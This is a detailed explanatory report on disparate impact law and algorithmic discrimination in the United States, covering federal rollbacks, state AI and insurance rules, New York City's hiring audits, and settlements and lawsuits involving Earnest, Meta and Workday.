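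### When using a proxy is disparate treatment

The usual test for whether a company that uses a proxy intends to discriminate comes from *Feeney* (1979), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans, almost all of them men, for state jobs. Legislators knew the law would disadvantage women, but the Court held that proving intent required showing they had acted at least partly "because of" that effect, not merely "in spite of" it.

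A lender probably hasn't committed disparate treatment under this test if it keeps postcode in its model because postcode predicts repayment, even if it knows that this lowers approvals for Black applicants. It probably has if it uses postcode to estimate race because it believes race predicts repayment, even if its only motive is profit. The test is harder to apply to the invented city with a north and a south, where area is useful only because it reveals group membership, but the lender may not know that.

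Intent has to belong to a person, since a model has none. Claimants may find evidence of it in emails or in an unconvincing explanation for using a feature. A developer who never tests for proxies leaves less evidence of this kind than one who finds a proxy and keeps it. Federal law gives some protection to the results of lenders' self-tests, but not to ordinary statistical analysis of existing loan files.

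### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. It also pushed them to ask courts to lift existing orders based on disparate impact, according to *Trump’s Executive Order*, a response by the civil rights coalition The Leadership Conference. The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* says the attorney general was also to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate impact rules.

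The Justice Department acted first on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money, including most hospitals and universities. In December 2025 it removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations. A 2001 Supreme Court decision bars private parties from suing under such regulations, so they cannot take over the cases the department drops.

In housing, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) announced in September 2025 that it would prioritize addressing intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. In January, HUD (2026) proposed removing its 2013 disparate impact rule. The Fair Housing Act would still cover disparate impact, but Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* warns that removing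 the rule would leave interpretation entirely to the courts, which could make enforcement harder.

The main document on credit is the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule in force since 21 July. It states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for an "effects test", the regulation's term for disparate impact. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

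The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. Title VII also covers practices that adversely affect someone's status as an employee, but the credit statute has no such language about effects. The best evidence against this argument is a 1976 Senate report, which said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices and named *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB acknowledges this history but gives the text more weight.

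The rule still forbids neutral criteria that act as proxies if they are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. Because the rule covers "advantaging", a lender that chose a feature in order to approve more Black applicants could also break it. The law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, says the CFPB signalled that lenders may still monitor outcomes by group.

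In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued two opinions. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) agrees with the CFPB about credit. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) can't take the same approach, because Title VII expressly includes disparate impact. It narrows each step of a claim instead:

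- Employers need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumed to be job-related.
- Claimants must prove that the practice itself, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices, caused the disparity.
- An alternative must be equally effective for the employer, taking account of cost and other burdens.

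Together these limits would defeat most claims about proxies. The warehouse could argue that segregated housing, not its software, explains why postcode affects Black applicants more. Demographic proxies generally depend on patterns outside the company, so a broad reading of the causation rule would excuse nearly all such proxies. The travel-time model might fail as an alternative merely because the data cost more, and any alternative that is even slightly less accurate would probably fail too.

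The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had brought discrimination cases against car dealers, followed in August. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the commission promises never to pursue disparate-impact claims under any law. It also gives up discrimination claims under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair" practices but names no protected groups. It will still pursue intentional discrimination in lending.

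The FTC also criticizes the statistics behind these cases. It calls estimates of race from surnames and addresses "dodgy" and lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect" methods. These race estimates have serious errors, but without them auditors often couldn't measure a disparity.

### What private parties and states can still enforce

American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that the president and the agencies can't repeal a statute. Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the June memo leaves private suits under Title VII in place. The memo guides federal agencies but doesn't bind judges. A claimant's options depend on the statute.

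| Area | Basis for disparate impact | Federal agencies | Private claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment (Title VII) | In the statute since 1991 | Have dropped the theory | Can sue |
| Housing and home loans | Supreme Court ruling of 2015 | HUD puts intentional cases first | Can sue |
| Other credit | Disputed, and never decided by the Supreme Court | CFPB and FTC reject the theory | Can sue, but the CFPB's rule is against them |
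| Federally funded programmes | Agency regulations only | Justice Department has repealed its own | Cannot sue |

Someone with a Title VII claim must file a charge with the EEOC before suing, but can still sue if the agency declines to pursue it. Older applicants may have less protection. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims for age discrimination since 2005, but two federal appeals courts have held that only employees can bring them, which excludes applicants rejected by a hiring tool.

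The legal risk of using a scoring model can depend on the type of loan. The Fair Housing Act applies when a bank uses the model for mortgages, but claims over car loans have to rely on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. That act protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A successful challenge to the rule might therefore do little for people turned down while it was in force.

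Two such cases are under way. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. The plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that help companies test for discrimination and so have a commercial interest in the outcome. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed another suit in Massachusetts on 29 October.

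States can also enforce their own discrimination laws, whatever the federal agencies decide. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). According to the FTC, its own statement does not override state law.

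### Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

Colorado went further than any other state in regulating algorithmic discrimination, but later scaled back its rules. Its Artificial Intelligence Act of May 2024 covered "high-risk" systems used for important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and healthcare. The Act required developers and organisations using these systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. Organisations using a system also had to run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact every year.

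Companies complained that the Act was unworkable and especially hard on small firms. The state delayed its start from February to June 2026. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump singled out the Act and told the U.S. attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the Act. The Justice Department moved to join the case, the first time the federal government had done so in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the Act for the time being.

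On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, provided the attorney general has finished the necessary rules. The new law avoids any mention of discrimination and drops the duty of care, the annual assessments and the risk programme. It mainly requires disclosure:

- Developers must tell the organisations that use their systems about known risks and the categories of personal data used in training.
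- Organisations must tell people beforehand that software will materially influence a decision, though a prominent public notice is enough.
- After an unfavourable outcome, an organisation has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in it.
- The person can ask for the data used, correct mistakes and request a human review, to the extent that a review is commercially reasonable.

These duties would do little to expose a proxy. Listing categories of training data doesn't reveal whether the data represent the people affected. A right to correct mistakes doesn't help someone whose accurate postcode lowers their score. Human review, which is new, may help some applicants, but it won't reveal a gap in outcomes between groups.

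Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, most organisations first get 60 days to fix a violation. Colorado's general discrimination laws still apply to decisions made with software.

The federal government may continue to put pressure on the states through the FTC, which has also proposed a policy on accuracy in AI systems. In *Comments of Free Press*, Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) object that the commission has no authority to dictate what AI systems produce. They call the proposal a "spurious use of Section 5", the same provision the FTC considers too narrow to cover discrimination.

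### Illinois and California on proxies in employment

Illinois has the most specific rule. Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to its Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use zip codes "as a proxy for protected classes" in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and other employment decisions. The amendment also bans employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for these decisions.

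The ban doesn't cover every use of a zip code. An employer may still need one to mail a contract. The statute doesn't define when a zip code becomes a proxy, so it is unclear whether the warehouse would break the law by using one to estimate how long workers will stay. The ban also doesn't name close substitutes such as census areas or distance from the city centre. An applicant harmed by the use of a substitute would have to rely on the broader provision on AI.

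California's employment regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, define a proxy more widely, as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected one. This is a test of proxy capacity with no numerical threshold. An employer breaks the rules if it uses an automated system or selection criterion, including a proxy, in a way that discriminates, so correlation alone doesn't make a feature unlawful.

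California does not require employers to test for bias, but testing can affect a lawsuit. A court may consider whether an employer tested, how good and how recent the tests were, the results, and the employer's response. An employer that found and removed a proxy would be in a better position than one that never looked, although the latter might be safer under a purely intent-based rule. Employers must also keep data from automated decision systems for four years, so a claimant may be able to reconstruct what happened.

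### Testing rules for insurers

States are the main regulators of insurance, so the federal retreat affects it less. Colorado's 2021 insurance law is separate from the repealed AI Act. It forbids insurers to use outside data, such as credit records or shopping habits, or models built on such data, if the result is unfair discrimination by race, sex, disability or several other characteristics. Governance rules have applied to life insurers since 2023, and the state extended them to car and health insurers in 2025.

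The state's 2023 draft of a testing rule for life insurance has more mathematical detail. Insurers would estimate applicants' race, then use regressions to compare approvals and prices by race, controlling for factors such as age and tobacco use. If the difference between a group and white applicants was statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points in approval rates or 5% in premiums, the insurer would have to find out which outside data contributed to it.

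The draft's 5-point limit is stricter than the four-fifths rule for products that most applicants get and more lenient for products that few get. If an insurer approves 95% of white applicants and 89% of Black applicants, the 6-point gap exceeds the limit, although the impact ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. If it approves 10% and 6%, the 4-point gap is within the limit, but the ratio is only 0.6. Errors in imputing applicants' race would also affect the results.

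New York's Department of Financial Services covers more types of insurance with less prescriptive guidance, Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024. It expects insurers to show that outside data do not serve as a proxy for a protected class in a way that leads to unlawful discrimination. The assessment resembles a disparate impact case, except that the insurer has to carry it out before anyone complains:

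1. Check whether the data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group.
2. If it does, establish whether there is a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation.
3. If there is, search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would still meet the business need, and document the search.

The department suggests several measures, including the impact ratio and differences in average outcomes, but sets no passing score. It expects insurers to test a model before using it, at regular intervals afterwards and whenever it changes materially. Insurers don't have to collect race data and can use accepted methods to infer it. Making the insurer search for alternatives solves a problem that claimants face in court, because the insurer already has the model and the data. It also leaves the insurer to judge whether an alternative is good enough.

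### Whether these duties force decisions based on race

The strongest legal threat to such rules is the claim that they make companies discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel starts from the principle that a government may not treat people differently by race, or make private companies do so, without an exceptionally strong reason. It argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, so an employer that fears a lawsuit will watch its racial totals and adjust its requirements until the totals look right.

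In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, New Haven had thrown out the results of its firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a case. The Court left the constitutional question open.

The memo also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel wants to read Title VII the same way, using disparate impact only to expose hidden intent. That reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the employer lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office acknowledges that finding but argues that there was at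 least a serious risk of intentional discrimination.

Civil rights groups reply that the critics misdescribe the doctrine. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) presents it as a theory that unequal outcomes indicate unlawful discrimination. But unequal outcomes are only the first step in a case, and an employer wins if it has a good reason for its requirement and no better alternative. Removing a pointless requirement also benefits everyone who fails to meet it. If the power company in *Griggs* had dropped its diploma rule, white workers without diplomas could have applied too. Many opponents of the CFPB's rule added that disparate impact is becoming more important as AI makes decisions harder to examine.

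The civil rights groups are right about what the doctrine requires. The critics' better argument is that a company may not want to risk a trial even if it would probably win. The FTC cites a commentator who says that many employers act as if the business defence gave them no real protection. That is plausible, but it supports clarifying the defence as much as it supports abandoning the doctrine.

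Algorithms intensify the dispute because a developer can compare many models and choose one for its smaller racial gap. Race then influences the choice even if the model itself doesn't use anyone's race. The Office of Legal Counsel says in a memo that even neutral measures are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. But it also says that refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity can be evidence of discrimination. An employer could therefore face a claim whether it adopts or rejects the alternative. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the memo complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing.

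### The Montgomery County case

The Supreme Court may soon say more about neutral criteria chosen for their racial effects. On 19 October 2026 it agreed to hear a challenge to how Montgomery County, Maryland, selects pupils for advanced middle-school programmes. The county began screening all pupils, not just those whose parents applied, and compared each pupil's scores with those of pupils at schools with similar poverty levels. None of the criteria uses race. The challengers, a group of mostly Asian American parents, argue that the county adopted them to change the programmes' racial make-up. *Can Public Schools Try to Boost Diversity?* (Walsh, 2026) describes continuing challenges to race-neutral admissions.

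In 2024 the Court declined to hear a similar case about a selective high school in Virginia, over a dissent by Justice Alito. An appeals court had upheld the school's admissions policy, partly because Asian American pupils' share of places was still larger than their share of applications. The challengers had wanted to compare these pupils' success before and after the policy changed.

That choice of comparison matters for algorithms too. When a lender replaced a model that approved 300 members of group A and 200 of group B with one that approved 260 and 240, group A still received more loans than group B, but 40 fewer than under the old model. If the Court accepts comparisons over time, almost any change that narrows a gap without approving more people will cause a measurable loss for some group.

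A ruling for the parents would directly affect public bodies, because the Constitution's equal protection guarantee binds governments. A city could face legal risk if it chose a welfare model because it flags fewer Black applicants. Companies could also use the ruling to challenge state laws that push them to search for less discriminatory models. White or Asian applicants might argue that such a search by a private employer violates Title VII.

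The ruling would not by itself repeal disparate impact in employment or housing. A bank could probably still test its models for gaps, because measuring a gap is different from acting on it. The constitutional standards for sex, age and disability are less strict than those for race, so the decision might not apply to them. A win for the county would not restore the credit rule that the CFPB removed or oblige any agency to bring a case.

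Some corrections should be defensible whatever the Court decides. In the invented city with a north and a south, area does not predict repayment within either group, so a lender can drop it as a misleading predictor, a reason unrelated to racial balance.

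## Voluntary principles and binding rules in practice

Colorado repealed its AI Act before it took effect, so nobody knows how companies would have behaved under it. Other instruments, from voluntary principles to court-enforceable settlements, have been in use long enough to provide some evidence of how companies respond to them.

| Instrument | Who must act | What the test covers | Who sees the result | Consequence of failing |
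|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Nobody | No set test | Nobody | None |
| NIST risk framework | Organisations that choose to use it | Risks the organisation identifies | The organisation | None directly |
| Company commitments | Companies that make them | Whatever each company chooses | Mostly the company | Bad publicity |
| Public audit of face software | Nobody | Errors by sex and skin type | Everyone | Bad publicity |
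| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain hiring tools | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Everyone | Fines for not publishing, but none for a bad result |
| Earnest settlement | One student lender | Its lending models and automatic refusals | The state attorney general | Corrections, then possible court action |
| Meta settlement | One advertising platform | Who sees housing adverts | A reviewer, the Justice Department and, in summary, everyone | Possible court action |
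| Workday lawsuit | Workday, if it loses | Whatever evidence the parties can get | The court | Damages or court orders |
| Dutch student grant checks | One public agency | Effects of a risk profile | The government and the public | Repayments to students |

### Principles, frameworks and promises

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and updated them in 2024. More than 40 governments have endorsed them. The principles call on the people who build and run AI systems to respect non-discrimination and equality, among other values, and to be accountable for how the systems work. But they set no test of compliance, so a lender could sincerely endorse every principle and never check whether its model uses postcode as a proxy for race.

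The principles have most clearly influenced other rules. For example, the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. Companies that changed their training data or stopped using a demographic proxy because of the principles are much harder to find.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards but doesn't regulate companies, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is more practical than the OECD's text. Organisations that use it are supposed to evaluate their systems for bias and document the results. But they decide for themselves which groups to compare, how large a gap to tolerate and whether to show the results to anyone.

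Legislators can give a voluntary framework legal effect by referring to it in a statute. Colorado's original Act offered a defence to companies that followed NIST's framework and fixed violations they found. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a similar defence for companies that discover a violation while substantially following NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. These defences give companies a reason to adopt the guidance, although a company can follow it carefully and still produce a discriminatory model. The guidance can also change without a legislative vote. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

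In July 2023 seven AI developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed voluntary commitments with the White House, and others joined later. One commitment was to prioritise research on risks such as harmful bias and discrimination. A company can meet it without measuring the impact ratio of any of its products. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about all their commitments. OpenAI scored 83%, but the average was about 50%. The scores cannot show whether companies acted because of the commitments.

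Microsoft provides a better example of changed behaviour. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested speech-to-text programs from five companies, including Microsoft, and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft acted on the problem only after this outside study. It acknowledged that its testing before release had not adequately covered the diversity of speech, and said it had consulted a sociolinguist and expanded its data collection. It described this work in 2022, when it published a new version of its internal standard for responsible AI.

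### A second audit of face software

Raji and Buolamwini found a larger response when they repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018, as they report in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The first audit had named Microsoft, Face++ and IBM, and the researchers had sent the companies their results before publication. All three had since released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini tested these on the same parliamentary portraits and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

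| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error rate for everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

Face software was improving quickly at the time, so the three companies might have fixed the problem anyway. The results for Amazon and Kairos make this less likely, because in 2018 both still made many more mistakes on darker-skinned women than the companies named in the first audit. But nobody had tested them in 2017, so how much they had improved without being named is unknown. Because the second audit reused the portraits, a company that knew about the benchmark could also have tuned its software to do well on pictures of that kind. The audit is good evidence that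 the companies responded, but weaker evidence of how well the new versions worked for other darker-skinned women.

No law required the companies to fix anything, so the change was legally voluntary. But it differed from following a principle unprompted, because outsiders chose the test, published results that named the companies and came back to check. Any of the companies could have run a similar test itself before 2017.

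This kind of pressure depends on outsiders having access to the product. Anyone could pay to run photographs through the face software, but a researcher can't easily send a thousand invented applicants to a bank or find out how a city's welfare model scores people. Publicity also matters less to a company whose customers don't care about the result.

### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers in the city from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that the tool is in use.

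Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a search by 155 students a few months after the law took effect. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every report published up to early November 2024 and found 44, covering 116 audits of particular tools and positions. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published a report, although more than 98% use software to track applicants.

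That comparison may understate compliance, because software that tracks applicants doesn't necessarily score them. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same model can have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. A missing audit therefore doesn't prove a violation. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

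Employers have a financial incentive to decide that the law doesn't cover them. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to about $550,000 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit with a poor impact ratio could help the plaintiffs. The audits that employers do publish probably show better results than audits of all covered employers would.

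According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the earlier search were above the four-fifths line of 0.8, while 53% of the audits in their own collection had at least one ratio below it. Most of this difference could come from comparing a percentage of ratios with a percentage of audits. The earlier search found 13 distinct reports with about 30 ratios each, so if 4% of ratios are below 0.8, the average report has about one.

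### What the hiring audits measure

The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool scores applicants, the share that scores above the median. The impact ratio compares these shares between groups. The auditor has to do this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but does not have to do it by age or disability.

An audit based on the median score can miss disparities in who gets selected. Suppose a tool scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and 50 from each group score above the median. The audit ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores, and 16 of them come from group A, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is 0.25.

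Missing data can matter just as much. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Some audits lacked it for most of them. The researchers worked out how far this could change each ratio. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

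s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose the tool selected 80 of 200 known Black applicants (40%) and 50% of white applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.8. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. If all 100 were Black, the ratio would be 0.53 if the tool rejected them all and 1.2 if it selected them all. With bounds like these, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

That assumption is deliberately extreme, because the same missing applicants can't all belong to every group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28%. The law also lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so the results often omit Native Hawaiian and Native American applicants.

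An employer's audit may contain little or no data about that employer. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, even if one interviews the top half of applicants and another the top tenth. If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data, as 16% of the reports did. One such audit used randomly generated scores, so its impact ratios did not measure the hiring tool.

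The law doesn't require anyone to examine proxies or training data. An auditor can complete the calculations from a list of applicants' groups and results, without knowing what information the model used. A hiring tool could rely on postcode and still pass, like the hypothetical bank that hid its use of postcode by approving half of each group. Wright and colleagues point out that employers usually lease these tools, and that neither they nor their auditors can normally see the developer's training data. The law places duties on employers but not on developers, who can answer questions about that data.

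Despite these gaps, some employers and developers have made broad claims about their audits. One developer wrote that its audit ensured that no bias influenced its screening features, but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

### Enforcement of the hiring law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly by responding to complaints, but applicants seldom know whether a tool scored them or whether the law covers it. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

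In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. These were only potential violations because the state auditors also lacked the power to decide whether each tool fell within the law.

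The department promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts bias audits for employers, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale described a department with a bigger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner interested in algorithmic decisions in *Don’t Try This in New York City*. The firm advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. So far, the evidence from 2026 suggests that the department is better able to enforce the law, and employers' fear of enforcement may have more effect than the fines.

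### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts reached its settlement with Earnest, a student lender, in July 2025. The case concerned the kind of proxy that critics suspected in Upstart's model. Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans, and gave lower scores to applicants from colleges with many defaults. According to the text of the settlement, the state Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white ones.

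The state also alleged that people at Earnest chose the model's inputs and weights without firm procedures for checking whether they predicted repayment. It said underwriters could overrule the model until 2018 and sometimes treated similar applicants differently. According to the state, Earnest then designed a second model at least partly to reproduce earlier decisions, which would have made any unfairness in those decisions part of the training labels. The state also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact.

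Rejected applicants could hardly have discovered the proxy themselves. Lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal, and Earnest's staff picked these reasons from a menu. At times the menu omitted some of the educational variables in the model, so staff chose another reason.

Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of the law. It agreed to pay $2.5 million, to stop using the Cohort Default Rate and a college's rank as inputs, and to test its models every year and whenever it makes certain changes. It must keep an inventory of the models, including the data used to train them, and send reports to the attorney general for several years. If the attorney general thinks Earnest is not complying, the state can go to court after the two sides discuss the problem. Upstart's monitor could not go to court when the company rejected its advice.

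The settlement's effect on lending is less clear. Earnest had stopped using the Cohort Default Rate in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement, and in June 2023 it had dropped a rule that automatically rejected applicants without a green card. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) says Earnest "will also discontinue use" of both, which makes the change sound more recent than it was. The investigation may have prompted Earnest to drop the green card rule, but the published documents don't say so, and they give no approval rates by race, before or after. The main change outsiders can verify on paper is that Earnest must now test and report, and the test results go to the state, not to the public.

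The legal basis for such a case has since weakened. Massachusetts argued that using the variable violated the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which no longer covers disparate impact under the CFPB's 2026 rule. The state also relied on its own ban on unfair practices, which the federal rule did not repeal.

### Meta's housing adverts

Meta's settlement with the federal government over housing adverts is unusual because it set numerical targets and outsiders measured the results. The government sued in June 2022, alleging that Meta's algorithms showed housing adverts to some groups more than others, partly on the basis of protected characteristics. The settlement, approved that month, required Meta to stop offering one targeting tool for housing adverts, build a new system to reduce disparities, and pay $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act (Justice Department,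 *United States v. Meta Platforms*). The new system mattered more than the penalty, which was trivial for a company of Meta's size.

An advertiser on Meta sets the eligible audience for an advert, and Meta's algorithms then determine which of those people see it. Under the settlement, Meta compares the eligible audience with the actual one using a measure called variance. For each group, Meta takes the difference between the group's share of the eligible audience, weighted by how many adverts its members normally see, and its share of the advert's views. The variance is half the sum of these differences. Suppose the weighted eligible audience is 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% white and 10% other, but the views are 10%, 15%, 65% and 10%. The differences are 10, 5, 15 and 0 points, so the variance is 15%. This means that 15% of the views would have to move between groups to match the eligible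 audience.

Meta's system tries to reduce the variance by raising or lowering the bid to show an advert to a particular person. According to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, it bases this adjustment on a numerical summary of the person and the latest measurement of the variance. It does not receive the person's race or sex, so the summary presumably has to carry some information related to them for the adjustment to work. Meta may therefore be using proxies to correct a disparity that proxies helped to cause.

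The settlement requires a certain share of adverts to stay within variance limits of 10% and 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for September to December 2023.

| Characteristic and limit | Target, adverts with at least 300 views | Result | Target, adverts with over 1,000 views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 91.7% | 94.8% |
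| Sex, within 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
| Race, within 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Race, within 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.4% |

Meta met every target, though by only 1.2 to 2.4 points for race. Nearly a fifth of adverts still had a racial variance above 10%, which the settlement allows. Meta had to estimate race from surnames and postcodes, and it counted someone in a group if the probability was at least 50%. As in other audits, these estimates can distort the measured gap. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to this cut-off in tests on invented data, but considered 50% reasonable.

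Guidehouse's independence from Meta is limited. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent, and the firm calculates the results from totals that Meta supplies. Guidehouse did find a technical fault that had made some of Meta's samples too small, but concluded that the effect was not big enough to change the verdict.

Imana and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that Meta can meet the targets without helping anyone. Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, and an advert gets 800 views from men and 400 from women. Cutting the men's views to 400 would reduce the variance to zero, but no more women would see the advert. Showing it twice to each of the same women would also work, since the settlement counts views, not people. Because an advert with 1,000 views counts as much as one with a million, Meta could also concentrate its efforts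 on small advertisers.

The researchers then bought pairs of real adverts, one with Meta's correction and one without. The correction reduced the variance, but it reached fewer people for the same money, so advertisers paid part of the cost. An approach based on splitting an advert's budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less. The problem therefore came from how Meta had carried out the settlement and what the targets rewarded, rather than from an unavoidable conflict between equal access and cost.

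Meta has extended the system to job and credit adverts, which the settlement did not require. The Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight would last until June 2026, and its case page lists reviews only up to December 2024. Researchers could use the paired adverts of Imana and colleagues to measure, without Meta's help, whether the gaps stay small without a court's supervision.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

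Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use, faces a private lawsuit rather than targets negotiated by a government agency. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023 after employers that used its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He argues that its screening tools disadvantage applicants by race, age and disability. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that a software company can be liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools. If that theory survives, developers could be responsible for proxies in their models, a responsibility that Local Law 144 doesn't give them.

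The EEOC supported Mobley at that stage. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the agency cited guidance it later deleted. The case has continued without the agency's help. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect applicants from disparate impact. The judge disagreed in March. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, in June she also allowed claims under California law to stay in the case, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the age question immediately.

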